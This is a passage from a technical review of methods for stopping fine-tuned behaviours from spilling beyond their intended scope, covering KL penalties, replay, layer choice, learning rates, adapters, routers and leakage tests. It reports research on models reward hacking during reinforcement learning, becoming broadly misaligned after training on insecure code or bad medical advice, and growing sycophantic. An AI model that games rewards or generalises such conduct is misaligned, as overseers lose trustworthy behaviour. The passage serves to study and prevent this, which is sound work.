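Both KL penalties prevented hacking, but the one on the training prompts also prevented most of the improvement in programming. The accuracy differences are fairly small. A gain of 4.7 points on the 150-problem test means about seven more problems solved, and results varied by several points between the three runs of each method. The difference in hacking, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

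Hacking almost disappeared under the training prompt too, even though the penalty didn't apply there. The researchers suggest that this is because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. The penalty made the exploit less likely in general, which may have kept the model from discovering it. Supervised fine-tuning demonstrates the behaviour directly, which would explain why goblins remained common under their training prompt.

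This helps prevent exploits, but when a developer wants reinforcement learning to teach a rule that the original model almost never follows, penalising change on out-of-scope inputs could also keep the model from learning the rule. Starting with a few supervised examples would probably avoid this problem.

### Full probabilities or sampled answers

Replay is closer to a KL penalty than it looks. If y is an answer sampled from the original model, then

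average of −log π(y|x) = KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) + H(π₀)

H(π₀) is the entropy of the original model's answers. It stays constant during training, so replay has the same expected gradient as the KL penalty.

Replay gives a noisier training signal than a KL penalty. Suppose the original model and the model in training both end 90% of emails with an emoji. The KL penalty doesn't push the model either way, because nothing has changed. With replay, each sampled email that has an emoji pushes the emoji's score up by 0.1, and each one that doesn't pushes it down by 0.9. These pushes cancel only over many samples. If replay uses one answer for each of a few hundred prompts, the model can fit those answers and still change how it would answer in general.

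C3PO restrains the model with replay. In 2024, Stephan and colleagues replaced replay with KL divergence at every token of the original model's answers, and the model followed the rule much less well in scope. They suggested that learning a rule may require subtle changes to the probabilities out of scope, which replay allows and full KL prevents.

The later studies did not find this cost. With Usama and Qadir's penalty, the models learned the relabelling rule as well as before. In the goblin experiments, KL and replay gave nearly identical results, as the formula would predict. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict:

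- **How similar the anchors were to the in-scope prompts.** Half of C3PO's restrained prompts were near-scope and came from the same categories as the in-scope ones. Most of Usama and Qadir's anchors were about unrelated subjects, and in the goblin experiments a fixed sentence marked the scope. A strict penalty costs less when the model can easily tell the two groups apart.
- **The weight.** C3PO's rule-following was already sensitive to the weight on near-scope prompts when it used replay. A full KL penalty, which leaves less room for change, may have needed a smaller weight.
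- **The model.** C3PO used an early version of Mistral-7B, and a later version was the model on which Usama and Qadir's penalty worked least well. Raising λ to 10 cut its medical gain from 5.3 points to 2.1.
- **The length of the answers.** Usama and Qadir penalised a single token, while C3PO penalised whole answers. This can't be the full explanation, because the goblin experiments also involved full answers.

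The first difference seems the most important because it also fits Stephan and colleagues' finding about the near-scope weight. Nobody appears to have tested this by repeating their experiment with a newer model and several weights. For a new rule, it is sensible to start with KL and switch the near-scope prompts to replay if the model stops following the rule. Customers of a fine-tuning service that accepts examples but doesn't let them change the loss can only use replay.

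Replay works this way only if the answers come from the original model. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a small amount of data showing aligned behaviour to prevent emergent misalignment and similar problems. Mixing that data into training was not enough. A KL penalty computed on the same data did better, and it also beat more sophisticated methods. At least some of the aligned answers came from an existing dataset, so training on them probably taught the model to imitate them, whereas the KL penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues saw a related problem when they added answers from another source, which tended to make their models less coherent.

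Every method that Azarbal and colleagues tried improved alignment but lost some of the intended learning. *Selective Generalization* reports that training for longer with the KL penalty improved this trade-off, and that separate work on the same set of bad medical advice also found KL more effective than mixing in data. Kaczér and colleagues got better results from added examples than from KL, but they applied the penalty to the harmful training prompts themselves, so the two studies mainly confirm that it matters which prompts the penalty covers.

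Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment can spread again once training continues without a penalty, so a developer who fine-tunes the model again should keep penalising change on out-of-scope inputs.

### Direction, tokens and weight

The formulas above use forward KL, which puts the original model first and suits a rule against emojis. Reverse KL puts the trained model first and suits rules that add a habit. Suppose a model that added a legal disclaimer to 0.1% of its ordinary answers now adds one to 20%. If we consider only whether an answer includes the disclaimer, the forward KL is 0.22 nats and the reverse KL is 0.88 nats.

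The direction also determines which text the penalty should use. For forward KL, the original model can generate its answers once, before training. Reverse KL needs fresh answers from the model in training, which takes more compute but covers mistakes that the original model would never have made. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* used forward KL for supervised fine-tuning and reverse KL for reinforcement learning, where the concern was a newly discovered exploit. No one seems to have directly compared the two directions for a rule with a limited scope.

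A penalty at a single token is enough when the whole decision is one letter. Usama and Qadir confirmed that this penalty also protected written answers to the same kind of question. Ordinary training changed 9.1% to 35.2% of these answers, while anchored training changed 1.6% to 3.4%. An emoji can appear anywhere in an email, so a rule about emojis needs a penalty on every token of the answer.

Averaging the divergence over tokens can hide the change that matters. If the final emoji of a 150-token email becomes much rarer, with a divergence of 1.61 nats at that token and none elsewhere, the average is only 0.011 nats. This is less of a problem during training if the task loss also averages over tokens, but a developer who monitors the penalty should look at the largest values as well as the mean. Developers can also penalise only selected tokens. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*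 (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this for maths training, choosing tokens on which the model was uncertain or had already drifted.

The best weight varies between methods, so values from one study don't transfer directly to another. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, raising the weight λ from 1 to 10 cut the medical update's leakage from 3.3% to 1.4% on Qwen and from 5.2% to 2.5% on Llama. In the reward-hacking experiment, a weight of 0.01 was enough to keep hacking at or below 0.7% under the ordinary test prompts, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

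The divergence the model reaches on the anchor prompts is more informative than the weight λ. In full fine-tuning with a high learning rate, the divergence stayed between 0.12 and 0.26 nats whether λ was 1 or 10, and leakage remained above 11%. By the flip condition, a divergence of 0.2 nats can overturn a probability gap of up to 0.63 between the top two options, while 0.02 nats can overturn a gap of only up to 0.2. If the divergence doesn't fall, increasing λ further is unlikely to help, and the developer should lower the learning rate instead.

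### Penalties that adapt to each example

A fixed weight treats every prompt alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead adjusted the weight during training to prevent fine-tuning from making a model unsafe. For each batch of training data, they estimated a risk score s between 0 and 1, either from the model's internal activations or by asking another language model to judge its answers. The loss was then

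L = (1 − β) · L_task + β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) · s

If β_min were 0.1 and β_max 0.9, the penalty's weight would be 0.18 for a batch with a risk score of 0.1 and 0.82 for a batch with a risk score of 0.9. The model therefore learns freely from harmless examples and stays close to its original behaviour on dangerous ones.

Goel and colleagues tested the adaptive penalty on five models with three to eight billion weights, using 300 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, about 97% of harmful requests succeeded. With the penalty, 1.7% to 9.1% succeeded, compared with 4.3% to 14.0% for an existing method that constrains fine-tuning.

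This solves a different problem from spillover. The penalty applies to the training prompts and stops the model from learning the harmful examples at all. A developer who trains a rule wants the model to learn it, but only within a scope. The idea could still be useful if the score estimated the probability that a prompt is out of scope. The weight would then be close to zero for an email to the boss, high for an email to the sister, and in between for borderline cases.

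Such a score would need to be reliable, and one from a general-purpose model may not be. When Usama and Qadir asked Qwen2.5-7B whether questions fell within a written scope, it recognised only 63% to 77% of the in-scope questions. Its judgements still worked well for choosing anchor prompts. Leakage was 3.9% for the medical update and 2.2% for relabelling on Qwen, measured on prompts the judge classed as out of scope. A few in-scope prompts among the anchors do little harm, but if the score controls the weight on training examples, it could prevent the model from learning the rule wherever the judge is wrong.

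## Training settings, layers and separate adapters

A developer can adjust the size of the training steps, the length of training, the layers being trained, and the training algorithm without adding new data or a new loss term. Poor choices cause avoidable spillover, so these settings are worth checking first. However, they don't specify where a rule should stop applying, and most of them reduce spillover only up to a point. A developer can also store the changed weights separately and use them only for in-scope requests.

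### One line for many settings

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, or to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine. The researchers then measured how often each behaviour appeared in the trained subject and in other subjects, such as cooking and cybersecurity. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell close to a single line after a probit transform, even across runs with very different training settings.

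The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, namely the point with that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 15.9% becomes −1. The transform stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 84.1% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84.1%. The line is

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

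Suppose that α is −0.5 and the slope β is 0.6.

| Rate in the trained subject | After the transform | Predicted value elsewhere | Predicted rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.7 | 75.8% |
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 54.0% |
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% |
| 15.9% | −1 | −1.1 | 13.6% |

For a model on this line, the behaviour's rate outside the trained subject can fall from 54.0% to 13.6% only if its rate within that subject falls from 84.1% to 15.9%.

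The researchers varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². On the largest model, they also varied the number of passes through the data, the LoRA rank (from 1 to 256) and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. These choices mostly moved models along the line. For unsafe advice, the slopes differed by at most 0.13 between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and between different amounts of weight decay. Using a small adapter therefore doesn't by itself keep a behaviour narrow.

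The line is only a rough guide for a new model. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. The line also describes only training data that show the new behaviour without examples of where it should not apply. Contrastive data and penalties on out-of-scope prompts supply that information, so they can reduce spillover without weakening the rule as much.

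### Training only the last layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these five models have between 28 and 64 each. The researchers trained three neighbouring layers at a time and froze the rest. For unsafe advice, with results pooled across models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, training the last three also gave a lower slope than training every layer. This held for all ten pairs, with a median difference of 0.28.

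A lower slope helps mainly when the model has learned the behaviour well. If β in the example fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and α stayed the same, a model with a rate of 97.7% in the trained subject would drop from 75.8% to 54.0% elsewhere, while a model at 50% in the trained subject would stay at 30.9% elsewhere. The researchers found a similar pattern when they paired runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three and had nearly the same rate in the trained subject. Across all 1,450 pairs, training the last layers lowered the rate elsewhere by a median of only 2 percentage points. Where both runs had a rate of at least 50% in the trained subject, the median reduction was 28 points.

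The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The behaviour was about as common in other subjects as in the trained one. The shared format may be partly responsible, since the user in the published examples gives a name and states a belief whether the subject is law or medicine. The emoji rule could have the same problem, because emails to the boss and to the sister also share a format.

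Training only the last layers may also limit generalization that a developer wants. When the researchers trained the Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages, training later layers again gave lower slopes. An emoji rule trained on English emails using only the last layers might spread less to the sister's emails but also apply less reliably to Spanish emails to the boss.

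Nobody knows why the position of the trained layers matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope did not consistently rise or fall with depth.

### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that models could often learn nearly the whole task before the spread began. This would not be expected if longer training only moved a model along the line, because stopping early would then weaken the behaviour along with its spread. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They saved the open models at intervals and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. The test had 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

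Broad misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and random seed. In five of them, the model had already learned at least 90% of the task by the last saved version that did not differ significantly from its secure counterpart. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93.3% after 8 of 40 steps and became misaligned only later.

By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the progress on the task. No version avoided this while keeping 90% of that progress. In six cases the models also became less truthful, and stopping training early prevented this in four of them.

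These findings can both be true. The study of the probit line did not train on code, and the medical results agree with it. Even for code, a model could follow such a line and still seem to learn the task before the behaviour spreads. Suppose α is −3.5 and β is 0.6. As the rate of the trained behaviour rises from 93% to 99.9%, the rate elsewhere rises from 0.4% to 5.0%. At 93% the task looks almost learned, but on the probit scale the model is less than halfway from zero to its value at 99.9%. A test of a few hundred answers could easily miss a rate of 0.4% and detect one of 5.0%. Schreiber and Goldstein did not fit such lines, so this is only a possible explanation. Model size could also matter, since misalignment from insecure code appeared under both seeds in only two open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

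Stopping training early can also leave a hidden problem that adversarial prompts expose. Given such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure counterpart.

For a rule with a limited scope, it still makes sense to save several versions and choose the earliest one that follows the rule well enough. The gain will probably be smallest on near-scope prompts, which most resemble the training data.

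### Learning rate and adapter strength

Customers of a fine-tuning service may be able to lower the learning rate even if they can't choose among saved versions of the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task and showed 76.5% less misalignment.

Usama and Qadir tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for LoRA training. The table shows six of them on Qwen2.5-7B, with gains in percentage points.

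| Learning rate and passes | Medical gain | Medical leakage | Relabelling gain | Relabelling leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵, one pass | 0.6 | 4.2% | 81.5 | 13.0% |
| 10⁻⁵, four passes | 2.0 | 5.1% | 82.7 | 14.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, two passes | 3.2 | 6.3% | 82.3 | 13.6% |
| 10⁻⁴, one pass | 3.5 | 8.3% | 83.9 | 19.3% |
| 10⁻⁴, two passes (default) | 2.2 | 9.9% | 82.7 | 21.8% |
| 10⁻⁴, four passes | 1.8 | 10.1% | 84.6 | 19.9% |

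Two passes at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduced leakage by more than a third for both updates compared with the default. The medical gain did not fall, and the relabelling gain fell by only 0.4 points. The small medical gains are noisy, so the differences between them mean little. Going lower gave diminishing returns, and the lowest medical leakage came with almost no gain. On Llama, no combination brought the relabelling update's leakage below 23.5%.

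The relabelling rule reached nearly its full effect in every row, which suggests that the default training was stronger than necessary. A developer can also correct this after training by multiplying the adapter's contribution by a factor s:

h = W₀x + s · BAx

With s = 0.5, the relabelling update's leakage fell from 21.8% to 8.1% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 14.9% on Llama, while the gains fell by only 3 to 5 points. With s = 0.25, leakage fell to 4.4% on Qwen and 7.5% on Llama, but Qwen lost more than half of its gain and Llama lost almost half.

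Margins offer a likely explanation. Suppose changing the label of a technology article requires a shift of 4 nats between two options, and the trained adapter produces a shift of 10. At half strength, the adapter would still produce a shift of 5, which is enough, but at quarter strength it would produce only 2.5. (In a real model, the shift is not exactly proportional to the adapter's strength.) Each reduction also leaves more out-of-scope decisions unchanged, because the adapter's effect on them falls below their margins. Scaling takes no further training, so it is an easy first response to an adapter that affects out-of-scope decisions.

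In full fine-tuning, a high learning rate did more damage. The next table gives leakage without any safeguard.

| Training | Qwen, medical | Qwen, relabelling | Llama, medical | Llama, relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 10⁻⁶ | 6.1% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 22.7% |
| Full, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6% | 24.8% | 16.8% | 39.2% |
| Full, 10⁻⁵ | 12.7% | 38.3% | 24.1% | 71.0% |
| LoRA, 10⁻⁴ | 9.9% | 21.8% | 15.9% | 30.5% |

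The higher learning rates brought almost no benefit. The relabelling gain stayed between about 82 and 84 points, and at the highest rate medical accuracy was 2.2 points below the original model's on Qwen and 5.3 points below on Llama. Full fine-tuning at the lowest rate leaked less than LoRA at its default rate in all four cases, so LoRA isn't always the safer choice.

A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ also kept the penalty on out-of-scope prompts from working properly, probably because each large step towards the rule disturbed more behaviour than the penalty could restore. The model had not simply memorised the anchor prompts, because the rule leaked almost as much on prompts from the set that supplied them as on other out-of-scope prompts.

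At 10⁻⁶, with a strong penalty and 64 anchor prompts per step, leakage fell to between 1.6% and 2.9%. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, it was between 4.1% and 9.8%, and doubling the anchor prompts to 128 per step helped little.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

Reinforcement learning leaked less than supervised training in all eight of Usama and Qadir's matched comparisons. Both methods trained LoRA adapters on the same data with the same learning rate. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model sampled eight answer letters for each question and received a reward for the desired one. The table shows the leakage in two runs with different random seeds.

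| Model and update | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9%, 8.4% | 5.0%, 7.4% |
| Qwen, relabelling | 21.8%, 16.3% | 19.7%, 8.6% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9%, 14.2% | 13.8%, 10.9% |
| Llama, relabelling | 30.5%, 32.6% | 27.3%, 19.2% |

Average leakage fell from 18.7% to 14.0%, a modest improvement compared with the variation between runs. For relabelling on Qwen, changing only the random seed cut leakage under reinforcement learning by more than half.

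Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why reinforcement learning might disturb a model less than supervised fine-tuning. It is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. Training makes the successful answers more common, so the model tends to find a solution close to its existing behaviour. Supervised examples can pull it towards a much more distant solution that satisfies the task equally well.

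For example, suppose the original model writes 60% of emails to the boss in its usual style without emojis, 10% in a stiff style without emojis, and 30% with emojis. Keeping only the emoji-free emails gives 86% in the usual style and 14% in the stiff one. The KL divergence from the original model, with the new distribution first, is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. For a model that learns to match supervised examples written only in the stiff style, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Both models would follow the rule perfectly, but the second would also write every email to the boss in the stiff style.

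Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only a model's successful answers gives the distribution closest to the original model's among those that always succeed. Under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest successful solution the model can represent. This helps explain why a strong KL penalty on the training prompts can block a rule. In the example, perfect compliance requires at least 0.36 nats of change, so a penalty that keeps the change below that must leave some emojis in place.

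Their experiments support the idea that how much a model forgets depends more on the answers it trains on than on the training algorithm. In a small image-classification task, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its labels were chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original. On science questions, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained only on its own correct answers kept its other abilities about as well as it did with standard reinforcement learning. A preference method that used fixed answers from elsewhere preserved those abilities about as poorly as supervised training.

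Supervised training can gain some of the same benefit if the model keeps generating new examples. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that one set of correct answers from the original model was not enough, but generating a new set at the start of each pass substantially reduced forgetting. For a rule against emojis in emails to the boss, the current model would write new emails to the boss before each pass, and training would use only those without emojis.

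*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that supervised training does less harm when the examples suit the model. When trained on demonstrations from a larger Qwen model, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a Qwen model.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the training example. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in its tests. That method doesn't suit a rule meant to change a confident habit, because it would leave out the tokens that teach the rule. If the model almost always ends an email with an emoji, for example, the token that replaces the emoji would be left out. The finding is still another reason to change as little of the original answer as possible, so that the training example conflicts with the model's predictions only at the emoji.

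Researchers disagree about how large the advantage of reinforcement learning is. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model performed worse on the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised training forgets far less than people think. It notes that some earlier studies used fixed settings or chose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It also cites a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which smaller rates reduced the damage at comparable performance.

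The mechanism isn't settled either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image task and 71% in language models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that this divergence does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the task more slowly.

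These studies mostly measured whether models lost abilities, but a model can keep its abilities and still apply a trained behaviour outside its intended scope. The goblin references in OpenAI's models spread at least partly through reinforcement learning. A developer who already uses reinforcement learning for other reasons may get slightly less leakage, but switching to it only to reduce leakage seems hard to justify.

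### Routers and conditional adapters

All these settings still produce one set of weights that handles every request. The alternative is to keep the original model and use the changed one only when the rule applies. SERAC, an editing system that Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, did this for facts and opinions by freezing the original model and storing edits in a separate memory. A classifier predicted whether a stored edit applied to a new input, and if so, a second, smaller model answered.

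With LoRA, the same idea needs only one model and an adapter that software can switch on and off:

h = W₀x + c · BAx

Here c is 1 for requests that should follow the rule and 0 for all others. When c is 0, the model computes exactly what the original would.

This works best when the software can already detect whether the rule applies, such as when the retailer's staff use a dedicated form for incident reports.

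When a rule depends on the meaning of a request, something has to classify each request. Usama and Qadir used Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether each question fell within the update's written scope. Their router sent the questions that the judge accepted to the updated model. The rest went to the original model, so the update could not affect those answers. But the judge also rejected many in-scope questions, so the router lost 10% to 25% of the intended change.

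Rule-breaking spillover can still occur when the judge wrongly accepts a request. Measured against the scope the developer intended,

leakage = share of out-of-scope requests accepted × share of those that the changed model answers differently

If the judge accepts 5% of out-of-scope requests and the changed model answers 40% of those differently, leakage is 2%. The wrongly accepted requests will mostly be near-scope ones, such as an email to the sister. SERAC also often applied a correction to unrelated questions about the same subject. Training the adapter better reduces the effect of these mistakes. If a penalty on out-of-scope prompts reduced the 40% to 5%, leakage would fall to 0.25%. A router and a well-contained adapter therefore work better together than either does alone.

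The judge's threshold should depend on which mistake is worse. For the rule against revealing another customer's address, switching the adapter on too often is better than missing a request the rule applies to. For the emoji rule, an occasional miss does little harm, so the threshold can be stricter.

A purpose-built classifier would probably do better than a general model asked a yes-or-no question, and it could be trained on the contrastive prompts written for the rule. Usama and Qadir did not test one. The classifier would need to read the whole conversation, because a message like "make it shorter" doesn't include the email's recipient. Switching on an adapter halfway through a conversation also adds computation, because the model must process the earlier messages again with the new weights.

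*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids an explicit classifier by having the original model read the fine-tuned model's answer before writing the final one. In two examples with a model fine-tuned for questions about food, the original model directed 30% of its attention to the prompt's added context when that context was useful, and 16% when the fine-tuned model had invented something for a question that wasn't about food. Two examples are weak evidence, and running two models takes more compute. The method also relies on the original model to judge relevance, a judgement that often fails when a rule is in the prompt. With an emoji rule, a draft without emojis also contains no instruction for the original model to leave them out.

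## Testing whether the change stayed in scope

Careful training makes spillover less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a developer still has to compare the trained model's decisions with the original's on the same requests. Usama and Qadir turned this comparison into a formal test, and most of the method here comes from their work.

### The test, step by step

1. Fix the scope in writing before training. The document should also state how much leakage is acceptable, which groups of requests need their own check, and how many versions of the model will compete.
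2. Collect in-scope requests, near-scope requests and a random sample of ordinary traffic. They must be requests that played no part in training, in the divergence penalty or in the choice of settings.
3. Run both models on all of them with the same settings and the same batches. Then run the original model again with a different batch size, to see how often it disagrees with itself.
4. Compare the decisions. For the emoji rule, the decision is whether an email contains an emoji, which a program can check.
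5. Look at the sensitive groups one by one.
6. Decide, using the limits from step 1. If the model fails, retrain it and test it on new requests, because the old ones have now influenced the training.

The scope has to be defined before anyone sees the results, because otherwise it can be drawn to include everything that changed, which brings leakage down to zero. Usama and Qadir guarded against this by recording a hash of each scope before training, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if someone edits the text. They didn't record how much leakage they would accept, so they later had to use a stricter test to allow for the four limits they might have chosen. A scope that covers all traffic also has zero leakage, so reports should state how much of the traffic is in scope.

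The near-scope requests should come from the categories kept back from training. They should also appear under varied system prompts, because a trained behaviour can be common under one prompt and rare under another, as in the experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Near-scope requests written for the test need to be kept separate from the random sample, because they can expose a failure but only the random sample shows how often failures will occur in use.

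### Leakage rate and containment

Two numbers summarise the comparison: the leakage rate and containment, which is the share of all changed decisions that fall in scope. If m is the share of traffic in scope, c the share of in-scope decisions that change, and ℓ the leakage rate (the share of out-of-scope decisions that change), then

containment = m·c / ( m·c + (1 − m)·ℓ )

Suppose 8.9% of 10,000 requests are in scope, the same proportion as for the rule that relabelled technology news as business news. If 23.7% of the 890 in-scope decisions change, that is 211 changes. A leakage rate of only 1.6% adds another 146 changes among the 9,110 out-of-scope requests. Containment is then 211/357, or 59%, so about 41% of all the changes are out of scope.

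The leakage rate is the chance that an unrelated request gets a different decision, here 1.6%. Containment is the share of changed decisions that fall within the rule's scope, here three in five. Because containment also depends on how common in-scope requests are, it is easier to set an acceptable limit on the leakage rate.

### What the usual checks miss

Most companies already test a new model before releasing it, but the common tests were designed to find other problems.

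Average accuracy hides gains and losses that cancel out, as they did in the medical update on Qwen. It also misses changes from one wrong option to another, which affected 2.2% of out-of-scope answers in this update. Some companies count only answers that went from right to wrong. Here they would have measured leakage of about 3.3%, a third of the true 9.9%.

Overall disagreement is the share of all decisions that changed, so it includes the changes the developer wanted. The relabelling rule changes at least 2.1% of all decisions (8.9% of 23.7%) even if nothing outside its scope changes, so a limit of 2% would reject a perfect update. A limit of 5% would accept that update, but it would also accept one that changed no decisions in scope and 5.4% of those outside it.

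Overall disagreement does help test whether an update made the model worse. The method in *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that two models are equally accurate wherever they give the same answer. If they disagree on 1% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one percentage point, and a developer can establish this without knowing any correct answers. When the models disagree more often, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Where labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling requests at random. A developer could use the method alongside a leakage test to check that the changes were improvements.

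Hand-picked neighbour prompts, the traditional test in model editing, cover only the mistakes the tester thought of. A tester checking the relabelling rule would probably write questions about other kinds of news. But the model had learned to prefer option C, and about 90% of the changes were in film reviews, exam questions and other material no one would have considered a neighbour. Neighbour prompts are still worth including, but they can't replace the random sample.

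### How often a model disagrees with itself

Some differences between two models' outputs are noise. Companies process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds limited-precision numbers. This changes the results very slightly, which can change a model's choice between nearly tied options. Usama and Qadir measured how often their two main models disagreed with themselves for this reason (the self-disagreement floor) on several kinds of output.

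| Output | Changed when the same model ran again |
|---|---|
| Letter chosen in a multiple-choice question | 0.71% and 0.95% |
| Written answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.2% and 0.5% |
| Final number in a maths problem | 4.0–6.8% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% |
| Substance of a reply in open-ended chat | 11.4% and 21.4% |

Even an unchanged model shows some measured leakage, and a test can't show that leakage is below this floor. For multiple-choice decisions the floor is low, and nearly all of it comes from questions where the original model was close to choosing a different answer. Leaving out the closest 4% to 8% of questions reduced the floor to 0.04% or less. Reporting leakage both with and without these questions shows how much of it could be noise.

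Chat has a high floor because a reply contains many tokens, and each depends on the ones before it. If noise changed one token in a thousand, 23% of 256-token replies would contain at least one changed token, and everything after that point could differ. Even with identical batches, adding a tiny random adapter, with no training, changed the substance of 23.2% of Qwen's replies and 27.6% of Llama's.

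This kind of test therefore can't yet cover free text as a whole. Anchored models mostly changed the substance of chat replies about as often as the random adapter did, and neither they nor the random adapter could pass a limit as loose as 10%. A language model judged whether the substance had changed, and nobody compared its judgements with human ones. Software that gives the same results for every batch size would lower the floor, but the random adapter's results suggest that long replies would remain sensitive to any change in the weights.

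A developer can often avoid the problem by reducing the text to the decision that matters. Whether an email to the sister contains an emoji is a yes-or-no question, and its answer should be much more stable than the wording. But the answer can still vary if the models pick their tokens at random. If the original model uses an emoji in 30% of emails to teammates, two random drafts of the same email will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) with no change in the model. To account for this, the developer can have both models always choose the most probable token, or compare how often each one uses emojis. With 1,000 emails from each model, chance alone would produce differences of up to about 4 percentage points, so comparing rates detects only fairly large shifts. It also misses changes that cancel out, as average accuracy does.

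### How many requests a test needs

A leakage test needs no correct answers, so it can use any stored requests that are a random sample of the traffic. The sample must also be large enough to show that leakage is below the limit.

If the limit is 2% and the true leakage rate is at or above it, the chance that both models make the same decision on all n random out-of-scope requests is at most 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. A developer who checks 149 such requests and finds no changed decisions can therefore certify that leakage is below 2%, using a test that would wrongly pass a model at or above the limit at most 5% of the time. A test that allows one changed decision needs 236 requests to meet the same standard, and the developer has to choose the number of requests before starting.

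In practice, people usually look at the results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good. This makes an ordinary test unreliable, because each look gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated models that should fail, with a leakage rate of exactly 2%, and repeated an ordinary test after every five requests. The test passed 33% of them at some point. Balachandran makes the same objection to fixed-size tests in systems that check the results continuously and act as soon as there is a verdict.

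There are tests that remain valid however often someone looks. One of them keeps a running score that starts at 1. The tester supposes that the true leakage rate is some value q below the limit ε, and after each request multiplies the score by

(1 − q)/(1 − ε) if the decision is unchanged, or q/ε if it has changed

With ε = 2% and q = 1%, each unchanged decision raises the score by about 1%, and each changed one halves it. If leakage is at or above the limit, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can stop and certify the model as soon as the score reaches 20.

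Since nobody knows the right q, the test averages the scores for several values, with half the weight on q = 0. A model with no changes then passes after 172 requests instead of 149, which is a small price for being able to stop at any time. A second version doesn't require a limit in advance and gives an upper bound on leakage that is valid at every moment. When nothing has changed after n requests, it certifies any limit ε for which

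(n + 1) · (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 2%, that takes 451 requests. The extra factor of n + 1 is the cost of leaving the limit open.

Few trained models have zero leakage, and the number of requests a test needs rises quickly as leakage approaches the limit. The table shows the median number each test needed to certify a 2% limit in the simulation, which checked after every five requests.

| True leakage | Ordinary test, repeated | Test for a limit fixed in advance | Test for any limit |
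|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 175 | 455 |
| 0.5% | 240 | 385 | 910 |
| 1% | 390 | 1,070 | 2,340 |
| 1.5% | 1,030 | 5,310 | 10,350 |
| 2%, share wrongly passed | 33.2% | 3.3% | 0.05% |

The repeated ordinary test seems to take little effort only because models that should fail it so often pass. The second column is the best choice for a developer who has written down the limit.

Real models can pass such tests. With the penalty on out-of-scope prompts, the medical, legal and relabelling updates on both main models met a 5% limit after 200 to 1,750 requests, and the relabelling update on Qwen met a 2% limit after 2,325. All six updates met the 5% limit again after retraining with new random seeds, on questions the researchers had held back until the end. No LoRA update met the 5% limit without a safeguard. On written answers to multiple-choice questions, five of the six updates met the limit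 under the test for any limit, and all six met it under the other test.

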